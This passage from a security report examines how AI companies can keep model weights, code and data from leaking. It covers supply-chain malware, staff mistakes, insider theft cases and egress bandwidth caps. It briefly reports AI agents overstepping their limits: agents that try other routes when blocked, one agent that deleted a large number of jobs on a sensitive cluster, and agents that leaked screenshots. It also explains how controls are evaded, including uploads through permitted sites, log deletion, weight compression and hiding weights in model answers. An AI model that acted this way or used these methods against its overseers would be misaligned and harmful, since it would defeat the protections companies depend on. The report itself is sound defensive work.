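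The table overstates the benefit of delays because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. A delay works because other people install or scan the new version first. Thirteen users reported the March LiteLLM release to PyPI, and the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the malicious code had stayed inactive for a month, those users would have had much less to report.

A mirror that copies new releases as soon as they are published can prolong an attack. If it copies a malicious version in the few hours before PyPI removes it, the mirror may keep supplying that version afterwards. Mistral AI told its users to check private mirrors, caches and container images for this reason.

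### Sending data to a permitted site

An allowlist can leave open a route that attackers have already used. Both versions of Shai-Hulud put stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, and a research cluster may well permit GitHub because researchers download code from it.

Default-deny egress still works better than a blocklist. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) reports that the malware sent its data through the file service of Session, an encrypted messenger. A blocklist might not include Session because it is a legitimate service, but default-deny egress would block it because research jobs don't need it and it would not be on the allowlist. After the first Shai-Hulud attack, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommended blocking webhook.site, a public service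 that receives data from any program, but a cluster with default-deny egress would already have been blocking it.

The usual defense against uploads through permitted sites is to filter by account as well as by destination. Connections to a site like GitHub are encrypted, so a firewall can usually identify the site but not the account. A proxy has to decrypt the traffic, check which account each request uses, and block requests from accounts that don't belong to the company. This stops a malicious package from uploading data with its author's own GitHub token.

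A proxy that allows only company GitHub accounts doesn't stop a package that uses the victim's own account. Borecraft's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a write-up on a personal website, reports that the PyTorch Lightning malware placed stolen data in public repositories under the victim's name. That is thin evidence about the incident, but the method is simple enough that defenders should expect it. Keeping GitHub tokens out of jobs prevents it, because the package then has no company account to use and the proxy blocks all others.

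The proxy can also let jobs download code but not upload it, since Git uses different requests for the two. Better still, the company can copy the repositories it needs to an internal server and take GitHub off the allowlist.

Some jobs must upload data, for example to an outside dashboard that tracks experiments. Data sent there helps an attacker only if the attacker can read it. The risk is small if the job's token can write to only one private project and cannot make that project public or create another.

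### Sabotage

Egress control doesn't stop code that damages files or results, because such code doesn't need to send anything. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the Mistral compromise reported that, on machines in certain regions, the malicious code had a one-in-six chance of running a command to delete every file. Inside a container, such a command deletes the container's own files and any attached storage the job can write to. If that includes the shared checkpoint store, the command could delete months of work.

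The defense is to mount datasets and old checkpoints read-only and to keep backups that no job can alter. Corrupted results are harder to deal with. Neither a container nor a firewall would stop a package from slightly changing the scores in an evaluation, because the job is allowed to write those scores. Pinned versions at least let researchers identify which experiments used the package and rerun them.

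Cryptominers fall between theft and sabotage. The Ultralytics payload stole computing time, and a miner normally has to contact an outside server to receive work and get paid. Default-deny egress blocks that contact and removes the profit, though the miner may keep wasting processor time.

### Verdicts for generic and targeted packages

Generic packages, like those above, are written for any victim, while a targeted package is written for a particular company by someone who has learned something about its cluster. Such an attacker would want information like the machine names and name server addresses that torchtriton collected.

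| Control | Generic package | Targeted package |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror with a one-week delay | Stops, if someone detects the package within the week | No effect if the code stays dormant for longer |
| Container without weights or credentials | Stops | Stops, unless the author can break out of the container |
| Default-deny egress with filtered name lookups | Stops, unless the code uploads to a permitted site | No effect if a permitted site accepts uploads |
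| The same, with account filtering and no tokens in jobs | Stops | Delays |
| Any egress control, against sabotage | No effect | No effect |

Real incidents support the verdicts on generic packages well. The verdicts on targeted packages rest mostly on reasoning, because the incidents above were broad campaigns. However, the October attack on LiteLLM does show that an intruder may spend eleven days preparing a release and bypass an approval rule to publish it. States also use this route. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon had linked a North Korean group to attacks on open-source packages.

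The conclusions about containers do not apply to fine-tuning or interpretability jobs that read the weights directly. A generic credential stealer would probably ignore the weights, but a targeted package could start copying them at once. These jobs therefore need stricter software rules than the rest of the cluster. A company can reasonably let an ordinary experiment install any package that has been public for a week, while limiting jobs that read the weights to a short list of pinned packages that its staff have reviewed.

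## Careless staff

Careless staff can expose data by copying a checkpoint to a cloud bucket (an online storage area) that anyone can read, or by publishing a notebook (a file that mixes code with its results) that contains a password. They may share a link that opens a whole storage account instead of one folder, or forget to delete a second copy of the weights made for a short experiment. An administrator may open the firewall for what was meant to be a week and never close it.

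Default-deny egress works well against many of these mistakes because the person making them isn't trying to get around it. It does nothing about mistakes made outside the cluster, which account for most of the documented cases.

### Microsoft's sharing link

In July 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link to download the files from the company's cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature, a signed code that lets anyone with the link use the stored data. The researchers could have limited it to the model files, but it gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023 and described it that September in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

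The private data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. The link also let visitors change and delete files. The models were in the pickle format, which can run code when a file is loaded, so a stranger could have replaced one with a version that ran malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded it.

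Neither company mentions a research cluster. The downloads would not have passed through a cluster's firewall, because the files were already in cloud storage, which sent them directly to whoever used the link. An egress rule could have helped only by blocking the earlier upload of the backups, and only if that upload had started inside a cluster.

The mistake was hard for administrators to notice because the storage account's settings showed it as private. According to Wiz, the user's browser creates this type of link and Microsoft's cloud keeps no record of it, so administrators had no list to check. Microsoft's scanner detected the link in the public repository, but the company wrongly treated the finding as a false alarm. Microsoft disabled the link two days after Wiz reported it, almost three years after the researchers had published it.

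### Exposures at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Wiz published the results of a search of GitHub for working passwords and keys leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. SecurityWeek reported that 65 percent of the listed companies with a GitHub presence had leaked some. One Hugging Face key, left in a deleted copy of a code repository, exposed nearly 1,000 private models, according to SC Media's *Study: AI firms prevalently expose verified secrets*.

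Those models were on Hugging Face's servers, so a thief with the key could have downloaded them without access to the company's own cluster. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a loss of weights.

Wiz also found keys in notebooks. A notebook saves printed output along with the code, so if a researcher prints a key to check that it works, the key stays in the file. Git keeps earlier versions of the file, so the company has to cancel the key even if someone deletes it from the latest version.

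A company can leak keys without publishing any code itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* mentions a company with 14 members and no public repositories that still exposed keys, and another with 60 public repositories that exposed none. Wiz also searched the personal repositories of staff and contributors, which is probably where the first company's keys were.

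In November 2026 the security company Claroc reported on Grok Build, a tool from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) that creates and publishes small web apps. Claroc found 37,571 apps online, 35,578 of which opened without a sign-in. Staff at SpaceXSI and its sister company X had made 24 of the open apps, according to Popular AI (2026, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*). One contained a sales map covering 594 accounts. Another held an onboarding plan with the addresses of internal systems, according to Cornelißen (2026, *Grok Build*).

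In Claroc's own paid account, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected. SpaceXSI says employee accounts start with "Only you." If so, the default could explain the 24 staff apps only if staff built them from other accounts. Staff had put the exposed business information on a public web host themselves. A cluster's firewall could have blocked that only if they had published from inside the cluster, and even then a company might well allow connections to its own publishing service.

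In a simpler mistake, the AI service 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files in one of its storage buckets, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), though nobody confirmed malicious access. The data was again in cloud storage, where a cluster's egress rules could not control who downloaded it. A single bad storage setting can expose as much data as several copies of a large model.

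Outsiders found all these exposures, so the counts cover only what was visible from the internet, not checkpoints forgotten inside a cluster. The cases are good evidence that public exposure is common at AI companies, but they don't show how often staff lose track of weights internally.

### Why simple rules usually work

Suppose a researcher on the example cluster wants to run a test on a rented machine and writes a script that copies a checkpoint to a personal bucket. Under default-deny egress, the upload fails. The researcher asks a colleague about the error and learns of an approved way to run the test on the cluster. Unlike a thief, an honest researcher has no reason to try another route, such as hiding the data in name lookups. The rule can therefore stop nearly all mistakes of this kind, even if a skilled attacker could get around it in an afternoon.

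This holds only if the allowlist is precise. Some cloud providers can serve every customer's buckets from one web address, so a rule that permits the company's bucket also permits the researcher's personal one. As with GitHub, the company needs a filter that checks the account, or a private connection that reaches only its own storage.

Storage rules cover mistakes that the firewall can't detect. An administrator can usually forbid public buckets across a whole cloud account, so one person's wrong setting has no effect. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. If Microsoft's researchers had used one, the same faulty link would have exposed only files that were already public.

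Anthropic restricts cloud storage locations and requires two people to approve access to weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document. Both measures suit this tier. Careless staff aren't trying to deceive anyone, so the second person only has to ask why a checkpoint needs to go somewhere new.

| Mistake | Effect of default-deny egress | Rule that helps most |
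|---|---|---|
| A job copies a checkpoint to a public bucket | Stops, unless the allowlist covers that bucket | A company-wide ban on public buckets |
| Someone publishes a notebook containing a key | No effect if it leaves from a laptop | Keys that expire quickly and work only from the company's network |
| A sharing link opens too much cloud storage | No effect | A separate account for outside sharing |
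| A second copy of the weights stays on a disk | No effect on the copy, but makes it harder to send out | Automatic deletion of temporary files |
| An administrator leaves a temporary opening in the firewall | No effect on traffic through the opening | An expiry date on every exception |

Model weights are large, which makes forgotten copies easier to find. A nightly search for files above, say, 100 gigabytes should return a list short enough for a person to check, although it would miss a checkpoint split into smaller files. Searching for model file formats would catch some of those.

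Encrypting the weights on disk also helps if a separate service controls the key, because a stray copy of the encrypted file is then useless without that service's approval. But a job that has already decrypted the weights can save them unencrypted, so fine-tuning and interpretability jobs need a rule about where they may write.

### Data outside the cluster and permitted sites

Once a copy is outside the company, its protection depends on the holder's controls. The company can cancel a link or a key, but it cannot recall a downloaded file. It also has to learn of the leak before it can act. TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub* reports that nearly half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to arrive or got no reply. A security address that someone checks every day costs little and can shorten an exposure by months.

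Permitted sites are harder to deal with because the company has good reasons to permit them. Hugging Face, for example, also lets researchers upload models, and one setting that the firewall doesn't control makes a model public or private. Here too the proxy can block uploads, and staff can use a separate export service for the few files they mean to publish. That service can refuse files that look like protected weights, or hold them until a second person has checked them.

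Coding tools create a similar risk, since many of them must send code to their vendor's servers to work. In July 2026 users discovered that xAI's command-line coding tool could upload the whole directory they ran it in. One user reported that it had uploaded a home directory, including SSH keys and a password manager's database (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). xAI disabled the feature and promised to delete the data. A cluster firewall with xAI's servers on its allowlist could have let those uploads through. A container that gave the tool access to only one project folder would have kept the keys out of its reach.

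### Exceptions that outlive their purpose

A researcher needs a dataset from a university's server, so an administrator adds the server to the allowlist. The download takes a day, but if nobody removes the entry, every later job can send data to that server, and so can any malicious package in those jobs.

A company that grants five exceptions a week and removes none has 260 after a year. If each one expires after two weeks, about ten are open at any time, few enough for one person to review quickly.

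An expiry date works only if renewal has limits. Microsoft's sharing link originally expired on October 5, 2021. The next day, someone extended it to October 6, 2051. Wiz's timeline gives no reason, but that person may have noticed that downloads had stopped working and wanted to prevent it from happening again. A better system would allow a two-week renewal and ask for the name of someone who still needs the link. Wiz points to a type of Microsoft link that lasts at most seven days, and Microsoft recommends an hour or less.

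Companies also have openings that nobody approved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to a misconfiguration that gave an outside company's test environment access to the internet. Anthropic later found that its first search for test runs with internet access had missed some. A small job that tries to reach several forbidden addresses every night, from each part of the cluster, would have a good chance of finding such an opening, which a review of approved exceptions would miss.

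An exception should never turn off the logging of its own use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in content filtering, not network controls, that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that disabled the filter also disabled the log of what it would have caught. A firewall exception with the same flaw would leave the company unable to tell whether anyone had used it.

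### Work delegated to AI agents

Staff increasingly hand tasks to AI agents, which often run with the permissions of the person who started them. Giving an agent a vague task and full access is careless, even if the person would never have made the agent's mistake. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that agents put over 13,000 images in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. A research cluster's allowlist probably includes GitHub, so a rule based on destinations alone might not have stopped these uploads.

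Agents also weaken the main argument for simple rules, which is that a person whose upload fails will usually stop and ask. An agent told to finish the job may try another route, without any intention to steal. A company should therefore choose controls for an agent as it would for untrusted code in a job. The agent needs its own account, with access to the files for its task and no right to create sharing links or change storage settings.

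Egress limits do not prevent damage inside the cluster. For example, an Anthropic employee's agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster.

### Workarounds and extra copies

Honest staff look for a workaround when the approved route is too slow or doesn't exist. Suppose fifty researchers need the same checkpoint, and each request through the permitted interface takes two days. If ten of them instead persuade a colleague with access to copy the file to their own folders, the company has eleven copies to protect, ten of which are missing from its inventory. Later changes to the original's permissions will not affect those ten copies, which are also the easiest for a dishonest colleague to take.

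Other strict rules can backfire in similar ways. If the cluster blocks a package that a project needs, a researcher may move the project and its data to a rented machine with no controls. If approval for one new destination takes a week, staff will ask for a whole domain to avoid asking again. Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits the damage from a stolen session. But if a long job can't renew its access automatically, someone may write a permanent key into the script.

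A company should count these workarounds as failures of the control, regardless of how much of researchers' time they take. A rule that blocks a hundred uploads but leads staff to copy five checkpoints onto laptops may leave the weights less safe than before, and the firewall's log will show only the blocked uploads. The company can look for these copies by searching laptops and cloud accounts for model files, and by asking staff which rules they avoid. Staff will answer honestly only if admitting to an extra copy doesn't get them into trouble. When several people have made the same copy for the same reason, the solution is usually a faster approved route.

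## Opportunistic insiders

An opportunistic insider is typically an employee who is about to leave, resents the company, or sees a chance to make money. When an upload fails, careless staff usually ask for help, while an opportunist may try a laptop or a portable drive. Opportunists won't break into a system or rewrite a firewall rule, so the company only has to close the easy routes, which is much less work than closing every route.

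The best-documented cases at AI companies involve documents, code and conversations. None of those below is known to involve weights.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip documents

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

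Prosecutors also gave a larger total of more than 1,000 files and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*. They said Ding disguised the transfers to avoid Google's security systems. At 100 kilobytes a page, a generous estimate, 14,000 pages would take up 1.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte checkpoint.

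In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft counts stand. The court had scheduled sentencing for September 1, and by October Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the US government sanctioned his company and four Chinese investment entities.

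Ding could already read the documents and needed no special program to copy them, so the first two of the four steps of a theft were complete before he started. He moved the documents out through ordinary uploads. In announcing the verdict, the Justice Department did not explain how Google discovered the theft. But the uploads continued for almost a year, and Ding still worked at Google eight months after they ended, so any response came too late to stop the theft.

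The judge described Ding's theft from Google as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still succeeded, even though Google has far more security staff than most AI developers. The destination may have helped, because Ding uploaded to Google's own cloud service. A filter would have had to check the account as well as the address to block the upload.

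### xAI's claims against a former engineer

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first twenty or so engineers, who had worked on its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on July 25 he copied confidential files from his company laptop to personal storage. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned three days later. On his last day, August 1, he signed a statement that he had returned everything. According to xAI, he had also renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs.

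xAI says it found the transfer on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent exfiltration. If its account is right, the software recorded the copying without preventing it, and deleting logs on the laptop did not remove that record. xAI also says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

The court's findings were much narrower. Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) on September 2, finding enough evidence to justify temporary restrictions. Her ruling covers only the period before a full hearing and does not establish that Li stole trade secrets. The order required him to surrender devices and accounts for examination and barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other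 competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue an order but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

xAI separately sued OpenAI. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, finding that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, and later dismissed an amended version. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that xAI never alleged that OpenAI had received or used the stolen material.

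Bloomberg Law reported that the accusation against Li covered xAI's "entire code base." According to xAI, the files were already on his laptop, so he too started with the first two steps done. He completed the transfer and had seventeen days before anyone responded. A sandbox or firewall on the training cluster would not have affected that copy.

xAI lists many other precautions, including background checks, security training and full-disk encryption. Encryption protects a laptop that someone steals from its user, but not one whose user is the thief. Money didn't guarantee loyalty either, if the allegations are true. Li had just sold about $7 million of stock, part of it in a sale that xAI arranged because it hoped to keep him.

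### Two OpenAI cases in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI accused a former employee of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* that the employee allegedly sent some of them just after midnight on his last day, June 2. Apple denies OpenAI's claims and says it found no OpenAI files on its servers. The files included pictures of the device and manufacturing data, which there is no reason to keep on a research cluster. If OpenAI is right, the employee had access to the files and finished sending them four months before the company went to court.

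In the other case, OpenAI found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television on September 30, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors charged an engineer with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had evidence that he planned to hide more devices, according to Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

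If the charge is true, that is too much preparation for an opportunist. The engineer also allegedly exceeded his granted access, since he had no authority to enter the room. The case still matters here because it shows that a cluster's controls do little to protect spoken ideas. The recorder needed neither an account on the cluster nor a route through its firewall. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to trace the device and identify the employee who had planted it. The criminal complaint also cites footage that placed the engineer near the room about six times in September, and footage from a camera added later that showed him checking behind the television.

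### The gap between cluster and laptop

Cluster controls protect only what stays in the cluster, and researchers are allowed to copy code repositories to their laptops to work on them. Those laptops connect to the internet through the office network or from home, where the cluster's allowlist has no effect.

Software on company laptops can block uploads to personal accounts and copying to portable drives. This closes the routes that Ding used and that Li allegedly used, at least for someone who gives up when the obvious methods fail. A stricter option is to keep code on a server and have staff edit it through a remote session that doesn't allow file transfers. Someone can still photograph the screen, but photographing a whole code base is so tedious that few opportunists would finish.

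The company can use a simpler rule for weights, because hardly anyone needs them on a laptop. The checkpoint store can refuse every connection from an employee's machine. The rule should cover small models as well as the largest, because size alone keeps only the largest off laptops. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop or a cheap portable drive.

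To test for exfiltration by this tier, a tester should log in as an ordinary researcher, try to copy a dummy checkpoint and a dummy code repository to a laptop, then try to send each one from the laptop to a personal account. A test that only checks whether data can leave the cluster would miss most of the routes in these cases.

### Removing the easy copy

The most useful measure for weights is to give most staff no direct read access. Staff who work through a permitted interface instead have no file to copy. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, and in any year one in a thousand would take weights if it were easy. The company should expect about one such person a year to have the chance if everyone can read the weights, but only one every 25 years if 40 people can. The real improvement may be smaller, since those 40 probably know best what the weights are worth and get the most offers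 from competitors.

When a job has to read the weights, the company needs to block bulk transfers. Default-deny egress stops the job from uploading them directly to a personal bucket, and write restrictions stop it from leaving a copy in a folder that a laptop can reach. These ordinary settings are enough to stop an insider who doesn't attack the controls.

Code is different because engineers have to read it to do their jobs. A company can limit each person to the repositories they need, which would have reduced the possible loss in a case like Li's. xAI says he had access to components across its whole technology stack. But a small team that builds an entire model may not be able to divide access much, and often everyone needs the most useful repository.

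### Theft around a departure

Departing employees are a good group to check, but the dates in these cases make that harder than it sounds. Li allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned, so cutting off his access at resignation would not have prevented it. A review of his recent transfers on the day he resigned might have found the copying two weeks before xAI did. The company could then have recovered the files, or at least confronted him, while he was still an employee.

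Ding's uploads began about nineteen months before he resigned and ended about eight months before. A review of recent activity at his resignation would have missed them, and a company that keeps transfer logs for 90 days would have had no record of them by then. Two years of logs would have covered the whole period. These logs cost little to store because a record of who sent which file where is far smaller than the file.

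Departure reviews also depend on knowing that someone is leaving. Ding was discussing a job with a start-up about a year and a half before he resigned, while he still had full employee access. Regular checks on everyone who can read valuable material are therefore better than checks triggered only by resignation, although the company can reasonably check people who have given notice more closely.

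### Logging and the fear of being caught

A log does not stop a transfer, so under the four verdicts it "only reveals." But if staff know about the log and believe that someone reads it, they may decide not to steal because they expect the company to find out. A log may therefore deter thefts that no technical control would have blocked.

For this to work, the log has to identify an individual. Research teams sometimes run jobs from a shared account, and a record that "the evaluation team" copied a checkpoint could refer to any of twenty people. Each job's record should identify who submitted it and go immediately to a system that ordinary users can't edit. Otherwise an employee can delete the evidence, as Li allegedly did on his laptop.

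The evidence that sandboxing and egress controls stop opportunistic insiders is fairly good, though mostly indirect. A company can test whether a researcher's account can read the checkpoint store or upload to a personal bucket, and the result applies directly to opportunists, who by definition try nothing more sophisticated. None of the public cases involved weights, which is consistent with these controls working but is weak evidence, because companies may not notice such thefts or may keep them quiet.

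Evidence for deterrence is much weaker. Court cases include only people who weren't deterred, so they can't show how many others were. Prosecutors say Ding disguised his transfers, which suggests that he knew about Google's monitoring and went ahead anyway. Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison, but he had been uploading for months without consequences, and that probably mattered more to him than the maximum sentence.

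A company could measure deterrence by notifying half its staff, whenever they start a large transfer, that the transfer is logged under their name. It could then compare how many unexplained transfers each half makes over six months. The results would be better than guessing, although they would mix honest mistakes with attempted thefts.

Deterrence also depends on what the employee has to lose. Someone who wants to keep working in the same industry and country has good reason to fear a lawsuit. The order against Li temporarily barred him from the work he had been hired to do. Someone who plans to start a company abroad has less to fear from a court at home, although the sanctions on Ding's company forbid Americans to buy significant stakes in it.

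### Verdicts for weights, code and ideas

| Control | Weights | Code and documents | Ideas in someone's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted interface with no direct read access | Stops | No effect for staff who must read them | No effect |
| Default-deny egress on the cluster | Stops direct uploads | No effect once a copy is on a laptop | No effect |
| Blocking personal accounts and drives on laptops | Stops copies of smaller models | Delays | No effect |
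| Logs that name the person | Only reveals | Only reveals | No effect |

Sandboxing and egress controls stop opportunistic insiders from stealing weights if the company removes read access from most staff and closes the path to laptops. They delay the theft of code and documents at best, and only reveal it if the path to laptops is left open. The volume limits that hold back weights don't help, because a code base is small enough to pass under them. No control on the cluster prevents insiders from taking ideas. Contracts and court orders can restrict what a former employee does with an idea, but only where a court can enforce them and the company can show that someone used it.

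The conclusion about weights also holds only if the employee cannot change the controls. An engineer who can grant their own account read access, or approve a new network destination for their own job, can bypass every control in the table.

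## Capping how much data can leave

A bandwidth cap is the one egress control meant to keep working after a break-in. An attacker who has escaped a sandbox, stolen a password and found a permitted site still has to send the model weights out over a capped link. The cap slows uploads to approved sites as much as uploads to unknown servers. It interferes little with ordinary work as long as most of what legitimately leaves the cluster, such as text, scores and graphs, is small.

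### How long a theft takes

An attacker needs at least T = S / R seconds to steal a model's weights, where S is the size of the weights in bits and R is the capped rate in bits per second. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. With a cap of 10 gigabits per second, stealing them would take at least 1,600 seconds.

| Cap on all outbound traffic | Full copy (2 TB) | After fourfold compression (500 GB) |
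|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Whether these times are long enough depends on how quickly staff respond. Suppose they take 24 hours to notice an unusual transfer and cut it off. At 100 megabits per second, sending the full copy takes about 44 hours, so they would stop it partway. They would be too late to stop a thief who compressed the weights first, because that transfer takes only about 11 hours.

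How much a cap helps also depends on how long the model stays valuable. If competitors will release an equally good model in six months, a theft that takes 185 days gains the thief almost nothing commercially, but one that takes 46 days leaves more than four months to profit from it. A model that could help someone build a weapon stays dangerous even after better models appear, so a company shouldn't count on such weights losing their value.

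A real theft would usually take longer than the formula suggests, because the thief has to share the link with everyone else. If stolen data filled the link, dashboards would stop updating and researchers would complain. A thief who used only a tenth of a 1-megabit-per-second cap would need 460 days to send the compressed copy. But a company has to leave spare capacity for busy hours, and a thief can use it without being noticed. One solution is to allow short bursts above the normal rate while capping the total sent each day.

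### How small the weights can get

A thief can realistically compress 16-bit weights fourfold, because RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4 bits per parameter. Some large models also consist of many specialized parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token (a word or part of a word). RAND warns that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. It recommends assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. For the example model, that is 200 gigabytes, which would take less than 19 days to leave at 1 megabit per second.

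Thieves can also shrink the weights without losing any quality. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports substantial redundancy in current models' weights, which software can remove and later restore exactly. The method also works on weights already reduced to fewer bits, so the savings can add up.

A cap chosen for the largest model protects smaller ones much less. A 60-gigabyte model, small enough for a laptop, would take 80 minutes to copy out at 100 megabits per second and less than six days at 1 megabit per second. RAND accepts that rate limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

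### Caps that companies and experts have proposed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as more experimental than its other new measures, most of which follow established practice. Anthropic says it aims to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before anyone detects the theft is very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise compromised the company's systems.

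The document doesn't specify a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. According to the document, setting the caps also improved Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic sees the caps as preparation for a possible move to air-gapped networks.

The security standard that these caps support is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes state attackers that target the company specifically and employees who can get access to the systems that process model weights. The caps may still slow those attackers, but Anthropic did not claim its measures as a whole would stop them.

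RAND's proposals do include numbers. The table applies them to the 2-terabyte model and assumes that the thief uses the entire allowance.

| RAND's example | Total per year | Time for 2 TB | Time for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: a server that sends out 400 kilobytes an hour | 3.5 GB | 571 years | 143 years |
| SL3: 50 accounts with 1 gigabyte a month each | 600 GB | 3 years 4 months | 10 months |
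| SL4: 5 percent of the weights' size per year | 100 GB | 20 years | 5 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 3 years 4 months | 10 months |

A company has to cap the total as well as each person's share. One researcher limited to a gigabyte a month would need about 42 years to remove the compressed copy, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. RAND's general target for this kind of access is less than 1 percent of the weights a year, while the 50 quotas together allow 30 percent. The SL5 limit allows a similar amount of data, but RAND expects such transfers to be rare and wants several people to review each one.

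### Software caps and hardware caps

A software cap is a setting in a firewall, a proxy or the service that provides access to the weights. It can give each account its own quota, warn a researcher who is about to exceed it, and allow an exception for an urgent transfer. But an attacker who finds a flaw in that software, or takes over an account that can raise the limit, can remove the cap in seconds.

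A hardware cap is a limit built into the equipment. For SL4, RAND applies the limit to every network connection out of the protected area and suggests using cables with limited bandwidth. Its SL3 limit covers only some ways of using the weights. Five percent of 2 terabytes a year is about 25 kilobits per second, less than half the speed of an old dial-up modem. No command sent over the network can make a limited-bandwidth cable faster, so the cap holds even if the attacker controls every computer behind it.

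However, the cable treats all traffic alike, so it can't prioritize a security alert over a researcher's graph, and speeding it up in an emergency requires physical work. The two kinds of cap work well together because hardware can limit the total amount of data that leaves, while software divides that amount among accounts and raises an alarm when one of them uses an unusual share.

### The dispute over whether caps are worth having

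The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some called them an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little effect on legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate work.

A cap of 1 megabit per second leaves enough room for work that produces text for people to read. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second. Even a thousand researchers reading model output around the clock would need only 100 kilobits per second, a tenth of the cap. Most scores and graphs are small too.

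The critics have a better case when researchers need a model's internal data. Suppose an interpretability study records 16,000 two-byte numbers from each of a model's 100 layers for every token. A 1,000-token document then produces 3.2 gigabytes, which takes about seven hours to export at 1 megabit per second. Researchers can avoid this delay by running the analysis where the weights are stored and exporting only the resulting graph, but they may have to rebuild their tools. RAND points out that many popular programs for debugging and interpretability need full access to the weights.

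The critics are also right about a model that serves the public. A terabyte of output a day averages 93 megabits per second, so the cap has to be around 100 megabits per second. At that rate, the compressed copy of the example model can leave in 11 hours.

The delay a cap causes helps only if someone investigates unusual traffic. The disagreement therefore depends largely on where the company puts the boundary and who watches it. A cap is well worth having around a research cluster that serves no customers and can do its heavy analysis inside, but it offers much less protection if the cluster shares its outbound connections with a public service.

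### Checking answers for hidden weights

An attacker who controls an inference server, the machine that runs a model to answer requests, can steal the model's weights without a separate upload by hiding them in ordinary answers. The attacker chooses words that encode the data, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to limit this.

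The method depends on a model's answers being nearly repeatable. To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then uses a pseudorandom number to pick one. A starting value called the seed determines the pseudorandom numbers, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can check which token the model should have picked.

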